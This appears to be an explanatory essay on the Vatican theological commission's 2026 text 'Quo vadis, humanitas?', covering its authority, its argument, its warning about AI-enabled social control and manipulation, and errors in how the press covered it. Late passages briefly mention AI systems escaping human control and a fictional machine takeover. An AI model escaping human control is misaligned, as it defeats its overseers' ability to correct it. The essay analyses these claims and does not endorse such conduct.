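# Warnings of AI-enabled social control and manipulation in the Vatican's "Quo vadis, humanitas?"

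## What is "Quo vadis, humanitas?" and what authority does it have?

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" (Latin for "Where are you going, humanity?") is a Catholic theological document on what it means to be human in an age of AI and biotechnology. The International Theological Commission, a group of scholars who advise the Vatican's doctrine office, published it on 4 March 2026. It has 164 numbered paragraphs and about 28,000 words, according to an estimate in a 2026 reader's guide by The Pillar, a Catholic news site. Most of it concerns Christian anthropology, the Christian account of what a human being is and is for. It argues mainly against transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and posthumanism, the view that no distinct human form needs preserving. It discusses AI much less, and the warning that an AI-saturated world may become ungovernable,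 with more social control and more risk of manipulation, takes up a few lines of paragraph 39.

### The Theological Commission

Pope Paul VI founded the Theological Commission in April 1969, on a proposal from the Synod of Bishops, an assembly that advises the pope. The commission's task, according to the Vatican's official profile, *International Theological Commission*, is to help the Holy See examine major doctrinal questions. It mainly serves the office now called the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith.

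John Paul II set out the Theological Commission's current statutes in *Tredecim anni*, a letter of August 1982. Under these statutes, the pope appoints the members, normally no more than thirty, for renewable five-year terms. The cardinal who heads the doctrine office, currently Víctor Manuel Fernández, proposes the names after consulting the bishops' conferences. He also presides over the commission, and either he or the pope decides which questions it studies. Members must be eminent scholars and faithful to the Magisterium, the teaching authority of the pope and bishops. Because the hierarchy picks these scholars and sets their subjects, their texts are unlikely to stray far from established teaching.

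The International Theological Commission had 28 members when its current term began in 2021, according to the National Catholic Reporter: fourteen from Europe, five from South America, three each from Asia and Africa, two from North America and one from Australia. Five were women. The previous term had ended in 2019, so the new one started late, as Catholic News Agency noted at the time. The Pillar reported 26 members in 2026.

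The International Theological Commission lists some thirty publications since 1969, on subjects as different as natural law and the fate of infants who die without baptism. Few of them make news, but some matter later, and The Pillar likens the commission to a "theological early warning system". Its example is a 2018 text on synodality, the practice of running the Church through shared consultation, which sounded exotic when it appeared and was still a reference point after two sessions of a worldwide synod on the subject. After "Quo vadis, humanitas?", the commission published another text in the same term, *Prendersi cura della nostra Casa comune* (September 2026), on care for the earth as a common home.

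### How the theologians made the document

The preliminary note to "Quo vadis, humanitas?" gives its history. A nine-member subcommission of the Theological Commission, chaired by the Spanish priest Javier Prades López, drafted the text. Its members included Reinhard Huetter, who teaches at the Catholic University of America, Josée Ngalula, a professor of dogmatic theology from Kinshasa, and Isabell Naumann, who headed the Catholic Institute of Sydney when she joined the Commission. The subcommission met repeatedly between 2022 and 2025, and the full Commission discussed the subject at its plenary sessions in the same years. The members unanimously approved the text at the 2025 plenary. Cardinal Fernández then obtained the approval of Pope Leo XIV and authorised publication on 9 February 2026.

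Piro's report for the Vatican's news service, *The International Theological Commission (ITC): Humanity's future lies in relationship, not technology*, dates the pope's approval to 9 February. The note gives that date for Fernández's authorisation and doesn't date the pope's decision. The two may well have fallen on the same day.

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" was published in March 2026, but its account of AI dates from 2025. Several footnotes give 19 August 2025 as the day the theologians last consulted a web page, and the most recent Church text they cite is from October 2025.

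Reports differ on the languages in which the International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026) first appeared. The Holy See Press Office published the 48-page Italian text in its bulletin of 4 March, with a note at the end identifying Italian as the original language. The National Catholic Register's *International Theological Commission* also says that the text appeared in Italian, with other languages to follow. But Mares (2026), in the 5 March news report *Vatican theological commission warns of replacing God*, says that it appeared in Italian and Spanish, as does The Pillar. These accounts would be consistent if a Spanish version was published separately, at the same time as the Italian bulletin or very soon after.

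The official English version came later, but its exact date is uncertain. The Pillar described it as new "this week" in a guide that places the original release at the beginning of March. Better evidence comes from a personal blog post of 11 March, *Quo vadis, Humanitas?* (rengithjoseph, 2026), which gives the long subtitle in the official English wording, beginning "Thinking Through Christian Anthropology". News reports from the first two days had each translated the subtitle differently. The English version therefore most likely appeared between 5 and 11 March.

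The first English news stories therefore quoted journalists' translations, which may differ from the official text. The official English is not always more accurate, so the Italian is the text to check when exact wording matters. In paragraph 22 of the English, for example, the result of technological dreams "comprises" our common humanity, which makes little sense. The Italian word is *compromessi*, "compromised".

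### What the pope's approval means

A Catholic document's authority depends mostly on who issues it. In an encyclical, a pope teaches in his own name. A doctrinal declaration, such as *Dignitas infinita* (2024) on human dignity, comes from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which shares in the pope's governing and teaching office. Both kinds of document belong to the Magisterium. The Theological Commission's texts rank below them because its members are advisers.

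In the preamble to the Theological Commission's statutes, John Paul II wrote that the pope and the bishops have received the duty of authentic teaching "in an absolutely singular way", and that theologians help them carry it out through study and effort. Under article 12, the Commission may publish a document that a majority of its members has approved, provided the Apostolic See (the pope and his offices) has no difficulty with it. If the members have approved a text only in general terms, it may be published as the personal work of individual theologians, and the Commission as a whole takes no responsibility for it.

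According to the preliminary note, the members approved "Quo vadis, humanitas?" *in forma specifica* ("in specific form"). This phrase means that in their own vote they took responsibility for the text as it stands. It has no bearing on how the pope approved it.

The note doesn't specify what Leo XIV's approval meant, but read with article 12, it most naturally means that he cleared the document for release. It is reasonable to infer that he knew of the document, saw nothing in it that should stop publication, and probably welcomed its subject. His approval doesn't show that he adopted each of its judgements, and the note doesn't state that he issued the text or made it his own. Such notes don't always mention papal approval. The one in the International Theological Commission's *Theology Today* (2011) records a vote *in forma specifica* and an authorisation by Cardinal William Levada, then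 the Vatican's doctrine chief, but doesn't mention the pope. Leo's approval therefore gives the newer document a mark of favour that the older one lacks, but both remain the work of the Theological Commission.

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* distinguishes its own analysis from magisterial teaching. It describes *Gaudium et spes*, a document of the Second Vatican Council (the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965), as a text "with specific magisterial value", and paragraphs 25 to 30 summarise what popes have taught about technology before the theologians' own analysis begins. The document also quotes encyclicals often, and these quotations keep their original authority, so its authority varies from paragraph to paragraph. Paragraph 39, which contains the warning on control and manipulation, has no quotations or footnotes. It rests on the theologians' own judgement and on whatever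 evidence a reader can find for it. Ten weeks after publication, Leo XIV (2026) addressed AI in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which has a higher rank.

### The four chapters

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* marks the sixtieth anniversary of *Gaudium et spes* ("Joy and hope"), which the Second Vatican Council issued on 7 December 1965 to set out how the Church should relate to the modern world. It describes *Gaudium et spes* as the first text of its rank to offer a systematic Christian view of the human being. The new document is meant to restate that view for people who now ask whether human nature itself is open to redesign.

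"Quo vadis, humanitas?" takes the word "integral", which recurs throughout, from the Council's teaching and from later popes. In Catholic usage, integral development means what Paul VI called for in a 1967 encyclical, the development "of each human being and of the whole human being". A technology falls short of this if it enriches only a few people, or if it makes everybody richer while weakening their friendships or their relation to God.

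The first chapter, on development, reviews papal teaching and then examines how digital technology affects people's relations with nature, others, themselves and God. It closes with the case against transhumanism and posthumanism. The theologians object that these movements begin from resentment of the human condition and make a person's acceptance depend on becoming more perfect. They also foresee a split between an enhanced humanity and a leftover one, and complain that both movements treat religion as an obstacle to research.

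The second chapter, the longest at 43 paragraphs, is about vocation, in a sense that covers everyone and not only priests and nuns. The theologians describe every human life as an answer to a call from God, which comes before any plan the person makes and is answered in a particular time and place, within a family and a people. The third chapter is about identity, which they describe as both a gift and a task, since nobody chooses the body or the parents they start with, yet each person still has to make a life out of them. From this they argue against treating the body as raw material, and they take disability as a reminder that dependence is part of every human life.

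The fourth chapter of "Quo vadis, humanitas?" describes the human condition as "dramatic". It uses the word almost as a technical term, to mean that people become themselves through free choices in history and can fail. It identifies four tensions in every life, between matter and spirit, man and woman, individual and community, and finite and infinite. It says that transhumanists and posthumanists try to simplify these tensions away, whereas Christians find them reconciled in Christ. The document's conclusion presents divinisation, a share in God's own life that people receive by grace, as the true way of going beyond the human. Its last paragraph is about the poor, who stand to lose most from technologies that favour people who already have power.

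### Where AI comes in

*Quo vadis, humanitas?* names AI in eleven of its 164 paragraphs and discusses it at length only in paragraphs 36 to 41. It criticizes transhumanism and posthumanism from the introduction to the conclusion. Mares judged that the document's sharpest critique falls on these two movements, and the space given to them supports her judgment. A report of the same title by Agenzia SIR, the Italian bishops' news agency, describes the document's aim as discernment, which in Church language means sorting what is good in a development from what is harmful. The document does not set out to condemn technology.

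"Quo vadis, humanitas?" distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism more sharply than Agenzia SIR, which describes posthumanism as taking the logic of transhumanism further. Transhumanists, among whom the theologians cite Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, keep the human individual at the centre and want that individual to live longer, perform better and perhaps never die. Posthumanists such as Rosi Braidotti doubt that humans deserve the central place. They favour the hybrid or cyborg and regard the boundary between people and machines as fluid. The theologians see arrogance in the first position and a flight from reality in the second, though they concede in a footnote that some transhumanists have a "posthuman ideal" of their own.

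"Quo vadis, humanitas?" connects AI to this argument in two ways. It classes AI and social media as "intellectual technologies", tools that change what and how people think, whereas a car or a railway mainly changes how they travel. It also holds that transhumanist hopes depend on the kind of knowledge AI offers, which is calculation without a body, limits or ties to other people.

"Quo vadis, humanitas?" also divides AI into two kinds. Paragraph 37 defines narrow AI as systems that quickly process large amounts of data through analysis and probability calculations, for the many civil and military applications already in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. Paragraph 38 describes it as a future technology able to replace all the "computational and operational aspects" of human intelligence, thanks to computing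 speeds that quantum processors will one day make possible.

Requiring quantum processors for AGI is odd, because most definitions of AGI depend on what a system can do, whatever hardware it runs on, and the leading models of 2026 run on conventional chips. Those models also don't fit well into the division between narrow AI and AGI. They match the description of narrow AI because they process data and calculate probabilities, but a single model can do tasks as different as drafting a contract, writing software and proving a theorem. Paragraph 39, which discusses social control and manipulation, refers only to "AI" without specifying which kind.

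## What does the document say about control and manipulation?

Paragraph 39 has four sentences, and the warning about social control and manipulation is the last and shortest. In the first, the theologians ask whether it is enough to think of the human being as *homo faber*, the maker of tools, and as *homo technologicus*, a being whom AI supports at every turn. Their main claim about AI comes almost in passing, at the end of this question: AI "subtly saturates and determines every aspect of life". A reader could take this as part of the view they are questioning, but in the next sentence they treat it as a fact about the present.

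In the Italian text published by the Holy See Press Office (2026), the second sentence begins *Ne è risultato*, "from this has resulted", so the "hyperconnected" world it describes has already arrived. In that world economic, political, social and military "dynamics" are speeding up, and they "risk becoming uncontrollable and therefore ungovernable". The Italian verb (*rischiano*) and both adjectives are plural, so they refer to the dynamics, since "world", "acceleration" and "AI" are all singular. The official English version also uses the plural, "which risk". The theologians worry that AI will make markets, politics and armed conflict, among other things, move too fast for anyone to steer. They don't write here that AI systems themselves are slipping out of control. The Italian has "social *or* military", which allows any one of the four dynamics to become uncontrollable by itself, while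 the "and" in the English can suggest that all four do so together.

According to the third sentence, people's actions in such a world become "material to be analysed and shaped" for purposes of power or of the market, and these purposes are "not always transparent". They are presumably the purposes of governments and companies, though the theologians mention neither.

The theologians then warn that "social control and the risk of manipulation increase." In both Italian and English, "risk" applies only to manipulation. The theologians state as a fact that social control is growing, and say that manipulation is becoming more likely. A Gulf News report, Gajitos's *AI could enable 'social control', warns Vatican*, described both as risks. The Italian *controllo* is also broader than the English "control". It covers checking and inspecting, as at a passport desk, so *controllo sociale* can suggest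 watching people as well as directing them.

The theologians define neither social control nor manipulation. Elsewhere, they mostly use "manipulation" for what people do to things. In paragraph 29 they describe a person who faces reality as if it were formless and "entirely available for manipulation". In paragraph 110 they deny that the world is a set of objects to manipulate, and in paragraph 141 they complain that people manipulate things for profit alone. The clearest exception is paragraph 44, where they quote Pope Francis on the dangers that young people meet online. Given these passages, the end of paragraph 39 seems to cover more than propaganda or deceptive advertising. If human action has become "material", then whoever has the means can handle people as they would handle things, whether by lying to them or in other ways.

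### How the theologians reach the warning

The argument starts in paragraph 32 with the claim that tools condition the people who use them "to some extent". The example is motorways and high-speed railways, which spread work over a larger area and make quick journeys possible, so people move about more and organise their jobs and families differently. These changes can happen without anyone intending them. This is the best-supported step in the argument, because the example is familiar and the claim is limited. The theologians add that "intellectual technologies" such as AI have a stronger effect. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it, and motorways can also change people's lives a great deal.

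The theologians go further in paragraph 33, concluding that digital technology is "no longer just a tool" but an environment in which people live, because they use it to express themselves, form identities and keep up relationships. The difference matters because a person can put a tool down. In paragraph 42 the theologians write that the human family could hardly exist now without these media. This is an exaggeration, but it shows what they mean by an environment.

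A footnote at this point refers to the Onlife Initiative's *The Onlife Manifesto*, a short text on digital life by scholars whom the European Commission had brought together. In his introduction to the book edition, Floridi (2015), the philosopher who chaired the group, makes the same claim that digital technologies are "not mere tools but rather environmental forces". He says they affect people's idea of themselves, their dealings with each other, their conception of reality and their dealings with it. The theologians similarly list four relationships, which are those people have with nature, with others, with themselves and with God.

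The manifesto also creates a difficulty for the next step, in which AI saturates life and a hyperconnected world results. The theologians put "hyperconnected" in quotation marks and give no source, but the manifesto's subtitle is *Being Human in a Hyperconnected Era*, and Floridi dates its release to 8 February 2013, almost ten years before ChatGPT appeared. (The theologians date the book to 2009, perhaps because its copyright page gives that year for the cover picture.) Some AI was already sorting search results and choosing advertisements in 2013, so it may have played a part, but if the world was hyperconnected by then, the AI of the 2020s did not make it so.

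The acceleration has an even longer history. In paragraph 66 the theologians again describe history as speeding up, and they cite *Gaudium et spes*, which dates from 1965. AI may well have added to the pace. One could argue, for instance, that software reacts faster than a parliament or a general staff can meet. But the theologians assert that AI is the cause without giving this or any other argument.

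The phrase "uncontrollable and therefore ungovernable" implies that people cannot govern what they cannot control. Governments rarely control an economy or an epidemic in the sense of deciding what happens next, but they do govern them to some extent, with taxes, public spending and quarantine rules. The Onlife Initiative rejects a very similar inference. Its members accept that the things people have made, taken as a whole, have escaped human control, but add that this loss "is not necessarily dramatic". They borrow the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between orders that grow by themselves and orders that people construct. In their view, people should learn which parts of the new environment they can redesign and which they must treat as given, like the weather, and compulsive attempts to regain control of everything will fail. The theologians cite this text six paragraphs earlier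 but do not answer its argument.

The least explained step in "Quo vadis, humanitas?" is the one from a fast-moving world to people as "material", since speed alone doesn't turn anyone into material. The missing premise is probably in paragraph 29, which summarises Pope Francis's criticism of a "paradigm of power", an outlook in which whoever has the technical means regards everything else as there for their own use. Francis was thinking chiefly of nature, and in paragraph 39 the theologians extend the idea to human conduct. According to paragraph 36, AI provides the technical means because it can find patterns in more data than any person could go through.

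With those two premises added, the argument is reasonable. People spend much of their lives in a digital environment that records what they do, and the organisations that run it are inclined to use whatever they can. In paragraph 39, the theologians don't mention any of the Onlife Initiative's examples, which would have helped here: profiling, targeted advertising, and price discrimination (charging customers different prices for the same thing).

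The theologians give no measure, starting date or comparison for the final claim, that social control is increasing. The paragraphs that follow offer some support for the part about manipulation. In paragraph 42 the theologians describe an endless market in news and personal data, some of it manipulated, and quote Benedict XVI on media that serve economic interests and political agendas. In paragraph 45 they write that online groups of like-minded people spread false news, and that pressure groups push political debate towards a contest of power. Paragraph 46 has the most original idea of the three. If schools and universities come to value only the kinds of knowledge that AI can process, questions about meaning or ethics will start to look like matters of taste, and AI could in effect determine what people are allowed to know. This would be an unusual form of control because nobody would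 have to plan it.

The same part of the document also contains evidence on the other side. In paragraph 44, the theologians credit digital media with providing independent information, protecting vulnerable people and exposing human rights abuses. In paragraph 45, they acknowledge that such media can give every citizen a voice, as in a direct democracy. These uses weaken powerful people's control over everyone else. The theologians don't try to show that the harmful effects outweigh these benefits, which they would need to do to show that social control is rising overall.

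### Algorithms, AGI and society

Paragraphs 36, 38 and 39 each contain a claim about losing control, but the claims differ in who loses control and over what.

| Paragraph | What escapes control | Whose control it escapes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Some algorithms | That of individuals, and sometimes of companies or states | Now |
| 38 | The consequences of AGI | That of human reason | In future, if people let parts of their own intelligence weaken |
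| 39 | Economic, political, social and military dynamics | Everyone's | A present risk |

The claim about algorithms may be milder in Italian than in English. "Quo vadis, humanitas?" says that algorithms are not always *controllabili*, which can mean "open to checking" as well as "controllable". The reason it gives in brackets is that nobody has disclosed the algorithms of some systems to any public authority. This explains why a state can't check an algorithm, but it hardly explains why the company that owns the algorithm can't control it. If the word means "open to checking" here, much of the problem is secrecy, and a disclosure law would help solve it.

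"Quo vadis, humanitas?" warns that the consequences of AGI might escape human control, but only where people have "consciously weakened or abandoned" abilities of their own. It also describes a vicious circle in which people ask AI to manage the problems that AI has caused, until the process becomes irreversible. The document attributes this idea to unnamed others and does not adopt it as a forecast. A machine that acts for itself and takes over the planet appears only in paragraph 52, as a fear that people express in films and novels.

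Any one of these claims could be true while the other two were false. Inspectors might examine every algorithm in use, and markets or wars could still move too quickly for governments. Society might become ungovernable even if AGI never arrives. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the others, and the document gives very little evidence for any of them. Paragraphs 36 and 38 have no more footnotes than paragraph 39, although paragraphs 37, 40 and 41 have five.

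### Social control in the opposite sense

In paragraph 39, "social control" is something increasingly done to people. In paragraph 69, the theologians use the term in nearly the opposite sense, for something that society ought to have and is losing. That paragraph, which doesn't mention AI, is part of a discussion of how digital culture weakens people's sense of history. They write that people are losing confidence in their ability to understand and shape the world because it "escapes practical understanding and social control" and ends up in the hands of gigantic bureaucracies with more information than they can handle.

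Paragraph 69 also differs from paragraph 39 in that the theologians describe technological systems themselves as "ungovernable". They add that total dependence on such systems makes people feel powerless and retreat into small, protected lives. The systems they describe need not involve AI.

For this passage, *Quo vadis, humanitas?* cites only one source, which predates the web: the 1985 Italian edition of *The Minimal Self*, by the American social critic Christopher Lasch. *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Critic*, Watts's review essay on Lasch's books, dates the book to 1984. A review from the time, The Christian Science Monitor's *Ever wonder what Freud might think about life in the 1980s?*, reports Lasch's view that identity depends on a self in relation to a world that lasts, and that this was now in danger. That explains why he is cited in a discussion of lost historical memory. Others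 had raised similar worries before Lasch. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology*, a 1977 study of "technics out of control" as a theme in political thought, has a chapter on complexity and the loss of agency. Paragraph 69 criticises large modern organisations in general, for problems that AI may make worse but did not start.

The two senses of social control are compatible, because an institution's control over people can grow while their control over it shrinks. Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applicants. The bank learns a great deal about each of them, but an applicant it turns down may have no way to find out why and no one to complain to. The Onlife Initiative discussed both fears under the heading "In the Corner of Frankenstein and Big Brother". Its members wrote that too much control threatens freedom, that too little threatens security and sustainability, and that it had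 become hard to tell who controls what.

Paragraph 39 itself poses a harder problem, because it is strange that anyone could be so good at governing people if nobody can govern what happens in society. The overloaded bureaucracies of paragraph 69 don't sound like skilful manipulators either. The best answer is probably that control can succeed on a small scale and fail on a large one, as drivers on a motorway can steer their own cars but not the traffic jam. Each company might steer its customers and each government watch its citizens, while the rivalry between them sets a pace that none of them chose. The document doesn't give this explanation but is consistent with it. The explanation would also make the problem awkward to solve, since people usually correct too much control by taking power away from someone, and too little by giving someone more.

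### No names and no cases

The theologians name no company, state, product or incident in paragraph 39 or the other paragraphs on losing control. ChatGPT appears in the document only in footnote 57, in the title of a study of essay writing. The theologians come closest to real cases in paragraph 40, where they list decisions that people now hand to automated systems, but they don't say who has done so or where. In paragraph 43 they mention a crisis of Western democracies and political leaders who make important decisions based only on their own will, but again give no names.

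The warning gives no names, partly because of the document's genre. The theologians place paragraph 39 within "fundamental anthropology", the study of what a human being is, and in paragraph 37 they decline to analyse the different forms of AI. A warning without names applies equally to a police state and an advertising firm, and it won't go out of date when one product replaces another. But nobody can check it as it stands. Anyone who wants to know whether social control is increasing has to decide which countries, technologies and years to compare, and the answer could easily depend on that choice.

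## How accurately did the news report the warnings?

The first news reports mostly quoted paragraph 39 correctly, but several made it the main point of a document that is largely about other subjects. Much of this coverage is based on a single 4 March report by the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). Catholic outlets generally led with other parts of the text.

### How AFP's report spread

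AFP opened its report with the Vatican's warning that AI could lead to "social control" and "manipulation". The Star in Malaysia published the report in its technology news as *Vatican warns AI could lead to 'social control'*, and GMA News and ABS-CBN in the Philippines used the same headline. The Star's and GMA's texts differ only in spelling and layout, so they count as one report.

AFP quoted or paraphrased everything in paragraph 39 except the opening question about *homo faber*. Nearly half of the words it quoted from the document come from this paragraph. The official English version wasn't out yet, but AFP's translation is close to it and gets the difficult points right. In AFP's translation, the "dynamics" risk becoming uncontrollable, social control "increases", and only manipulation is described as a "risk".

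AFP's opening sentence is less exact. It uses the phrase "could lead to", which presents social control as a future possibility, whereas the theologians write that it is already growing. AFP therefore understates the warning on this point, though the article's sixth paragraph quotes the correct version.

AFP's report may also mislead by closing with the progress of generative AI in imitating images, music and text, which suggests that the manipulation is done with fakes. In paragraph 39, the theologians worry about organisations that analyse what people do and try to shape it, and they don't mention fakes.

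AFP's largest omission is the document's main subject. AFP calls the text "wide-ranging" and quotes it on the loss of a sense of history and on family relationships, but never mentions transhumanism, posthumanism or God. It describes the "never before imagined risks" facing humanity as risks "from tech". A Catholic News Agency (CNA) report, reposted on stpatrick.cc, gives more context by including the preceding sentence, which is about "questions so radical" that they threaten the human family's existence as people have known it. The theologians seem to have meant the dispute over what a human being is, as well as technical dangers.

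French-language outlets ran similar headlines, five on the same day and one on the next. Le Figaro, BFMTV, Le Matin and L'essentiel put "contrôle social" and "manipulation" in quotation marks, which suggests that they too were using AFP's copy. Of these headlines, only BFMTV's mentioned human relationships. CNEWS wrote that the risk of manipulation and social control "is increasing", which keeps the present tense that the other headlines lost but presents social control as only a risk.

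### The OECD's "AI hazard"

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the French-language headlines together in its online monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *Vatican Warns of AI Risks* (2026), classes the warning as an "AI hazard", meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than an "incident", meaning harm that has happened. The page labels the summary and the reason for the classification as AI-generated.

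The classification as a hazard is doubtful. A theological document is an opinion about hazards, whereas a hazard in the ordinary sense would be something like a faulty medical system that hasn't yet hurt a patient. The entry lists both the industry and the AI system's task as "Other", presumably because there is no system to describe.

The monitor's notes on the individual articles are also inconsistent. It classes the articles from Le Parisien, CNEWS and Le Matin as hazards, and those from Le Figaro, BFMTV and L'essentiel as "complementary information", meaning background or a response to AI risks. In its note on the Le Figaro article, it first finds that the Vatican's concerns fit the definition of a hazard, then rejects that label. The articles seem to have much the same content, so the differences probably come from the software that sorted them.

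The entry would not mislead a careful reader. The OECD warns on the page against reporting the information as its official view, and according to the summary, the Vatican reported no specific incident. But a researcher who counted the monitor's entries to see whether AI hazards were becoming more common would include a text about Christian anthropology in the count. The entry also adds no evidence for the warning, because it is a machine-generated summary of news reports about a paragraph that cites no evidence.

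### Errors in the Gulf News report

Gajitos's report for Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, contains more errors than AFP's. She seems to have relied at least partly on the Vatican News summary by Piro. Both quote the document as calling digital technology "a true living environment", where the official English text has "a real living environment". The rest of the quoted sentence is the same in both. Both also translate the Latin title as "Humanity, where are you going".

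The most serious error is Gajitos's statement that the world faces the risk of "technologies" becoming "uncontrollable and therefore ungovernable". A reader of Gulf News would conclude that the Vatican fears machines nobody can switch off. In paragraph 39, the phrase "uncontrollable and therefore ungovernable" describes economic, political, social and military dynamics. The theologians do call technological systems ungovernable in paragraph 69, but as part of a different argument.

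Gajitos also writes that the Vatican wants stronger human relationships to counter the "tragic consequence" of the artificial world. The phrase comes from paragraph 34, which is about the natural environment. Its "artificial world" is made of plastic, steel and concrete, and the paragraph also covers preserved food, genetically modified crops and the growth of cities. The theologians argue that people who can remake their surroundings stop treating nature as a guide or a limit, and then exploit the earth "without measure" in pursuit of maximum profit. Their example is the clearing of forests for intensive farming, which eventually impoverishes the soil.

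The "tragic consequence" in paragraph 34 is the "ecological debt", especially between North and South, meaning that rich countries owe poorer ones for the resources they have used up and the damage they have done. The paragraph's only link with computing is indirect, a complaint about pollution from extracting materials for technological products. It doesn't mention AI or propose closer relationships as the cure for deforestation. In a story about AI, though, most readers would take "artificial world" to mean a world run by AI.

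Gajitos's passage on how AI works combines three paragraphs of the document. She writes that generative AI can process large amounts of data "beyond the control of humans, entities, or states, making it unreliable". In paragraph 36 the theologians write only that some algorithms escape such control, and they don't mention generative AI. Their doubts about reliability, in paragraph 40, concern the data and the criteria that programmers use to process it. Gajitos then adds that the technology may replace human intelligence, with serious consequences. This comes from paragraph 38, which is about AGI, but she doesn't name AGI and leaves out the condition that people must first have weakened or abandoned their own abilities.

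Gajitos is closer to the text on the loss of historical memory, but her wording is more sweeping. She writes that digital technology has reduced everything to a "self-contained present". AFP translates what appears to be the same phrase as "a present closed in on itself", and includes the qualification that digital culture "tends to" have this effect.

Gajitos's report ends with a quotation whose source is unclear. According to it, people will settle humanity's future by how they handle present tensions, and not in "bioengineering laboratories". The sentence isn't in the first chapter of "Quo vadis, humanitas?", where the theologians discuss biotechnology and human enhancement. It would suit the fourth chapter, on the tensions in every human life. But it also reads like a journalist's summary, and Piro's article is a plausible source because Gajitos shares other wording with it. Gajitos introduces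 the quotation with "the world is reminded that", without identifying the speaker. Until someone traces the sentence to a numbered paragraph, it is safer not to quote it as the theologians' own.

### What Catholic outlets led with

Mares, writing for OSV News, an American Catholic news agency, opened with the danger of replacing the "living God" with a "virtual God". This warning comes from paragraphs 48 and 49, on religion online. The theologians first credit the internet with making religious information easier to find, and recall how much religious communication grew during the Covid-19 pandemic. They then describe a "religious market" in which people choose whatever suits their feelings and never join a community. Some believers, they write, trust search engines so completely that human guides seem unnecessary, and in extreme cases people ask for virtual blessings and exorcisms. In paragraph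 49 they compare this trust in machines to transhumanism, and warn that people may make their own god, one who offers salvation through technical performance.

Mares reports this fairly, although "counterfeit" is her own word. But neither paragraph mentions AI, so the "virtual God" is not a chatbot or a superintelligent machine. The headline over her report in the Western Kentucky Catholic is looser. In the headline, "a world governed by machines" takes God's place, while in paragraph 49 people trust that world and the virtual God takes God's place.

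CNA's report, which also appeared in the National Catholic Register, led with the idea that human life is a vocation. CathNews (2026), an Australian site, opened the same way and credited EWTN News. This lead is the closest to the document's stated purpose, which paragraph 18 gives as a proposal about "human life understood as a vocation". In its section on AI, CNA reports the claim in paragraph 41 that knowledge without a body or human ties threatens humanity's true good. A photo caption in the Register mentions manipulation, describing social platforms as places of "loneliness, manipulation, exploitation, and violence". The caption attributes these words to the theologians, who were quoting Pope Francis on the risks young people face online.

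Aleteia, an international Catholic site, led with the dream of a "superhuman" future. *Vatican warns against “tech superhuman” myth* (Esparza, 2026) describes the document as almost "a philosophical alarm bell for the digital age". The closest passage in the document is paragraph 23, where the theologians ask whether a superhuman phase might turn out to be subhuman. In the same paragraph, they accept that the desire to surpass oneself belongs to human nature, and object only when it means replacing or suppressing the human.

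The Vatican's own news service also made a mistake. Piro's headline places humanity's future in relationship and not in technology, which fairly summarises the document's message. But she describes transhumanism as the desire to improve people's living conditions, and posthumanism as the dream of replacing the human. The contrast comes from paragraph 9, where the theologians apply it to development in general and mention neither movement. Her description makes transhumanism sound benign, whereas in paragraph 14 the theologians call it "both naive and arrogant".

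The headline of *Tecnologia, social, IA* (Scandroglio, 2026), an article in the Italian Catholic daily La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana, is about the risk that the human being becomes an object. This is close to paragraph 39, in which human action becomes "material", but it fits paragraph 47, on people who treat their bodies as things to remodel, equally well. The news site LifeSiteNews objected to a phrase in paragraph 2 in an article headlined *Pope Leo endorses Francis' error of 'infinite dignity' in new Vatican document* (2026).

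| Report | Headline or opening claim | Closest paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, in The Star | AI could lead to social control and manipulation | 39 |
| Gajitos, Gulf News | Technologies may become ungovernable | 39, misread |
| Mares, OSV News | A "virtual God" may replace the living God | 49 |
| CNA, in the National Catholic Register | Human life is a vocation | 18 |
| Esparza, Aleteia | The "superhuman" is a myth | 23 |
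| Piro, Vatican News | The future lies in relationship | 18, loosely |
| Scandroglio, La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana | The human being may become an object | 39 or 47 |
| LifeSiteNews | The pope endorses "infinite dignity" | 2 |

### Did "the Vatican" warn?

"The Vatican warns" is defensible shorthand, since the Vatican published the text with the pope's approval. But it leaves out that the text was written by advisers whose texts don't belong to the Magisterium. AFP names them in its second paragraph (as the "International Theology Commission") but never mentions that their role is advisory. Zeale's *Vatican releases document on Christian anthropology and the future of humanity* mentions it in a clause of its second sentence.

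AFP followed the quotations with Leo XIV's approval and then his own statements on biased AI systems and military AI, which makes it easier to mistake paragraph 39 for another papal statement. The theologians raise both subjects in paragraph 40, so AFP could have quoted the document instead. LifeSiteNews went further and presented the pope's approval as an endorsement of a particular phrase, although its first sentence correctly attributes the study to the Theological Commission.

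The verb "warns" is accurate for paragraph 39 but less so for the document as a whole. InfoVaticana, a Spanish Catholic site, chose a better verb when it wrote that "the Vatican reflects on the future of humanity". "Quo vadis, humanitas?" calls technological innovations a great resource when people use them well (paragraph 31) and welcomes advances in early diagnosis and disease prevention (paragraph 47). Neither AFP nor Gulf News mentions any benefit of technology.

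Both reports also left out the passage that would probably have mattered most to a general reader. In paragraph 40, the theologians express "serious doubts" about automated decisions on medical care, loans, mortgages, insurance, criminal cases, the early release of prisoners, and police and military action. People can investigate each system that makes these decisions, but AFP's report gave readers only the general claim that social control is increasing.

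## Is AI development becoming uncontrollable?

Besides warning about uncontrollable algorithms (paragraph 36) and AGI (paragraph 38), *Quo vadis, humanitas?* describes an "intense race" towards AGI (paragraph 41). It says developers sometimes run this race without enough caution, although the goal is "still far off".

These claims mix control of an AI system with control of the race to develop AI. A company can firmly control its own model and still be unable to slow down because its competitors won't, and it could lose control of a model even if it had no competitors. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that the people in the race no longer control it. The evidence that AI systems are escaping control is weaker, though it has grown quickly.

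### What developers must disclose

The complaint in paragraph 36 about undisclosed algorithms has become outdated the fastest. Two laws now require developers of the most capable models to disclose some information about them, and a third will from January 2027. The Next Web described the European Commission's new powers under the EU's AI Act in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), and The Paypers described the two American laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

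| Law | Whom it covers | What they must disclose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
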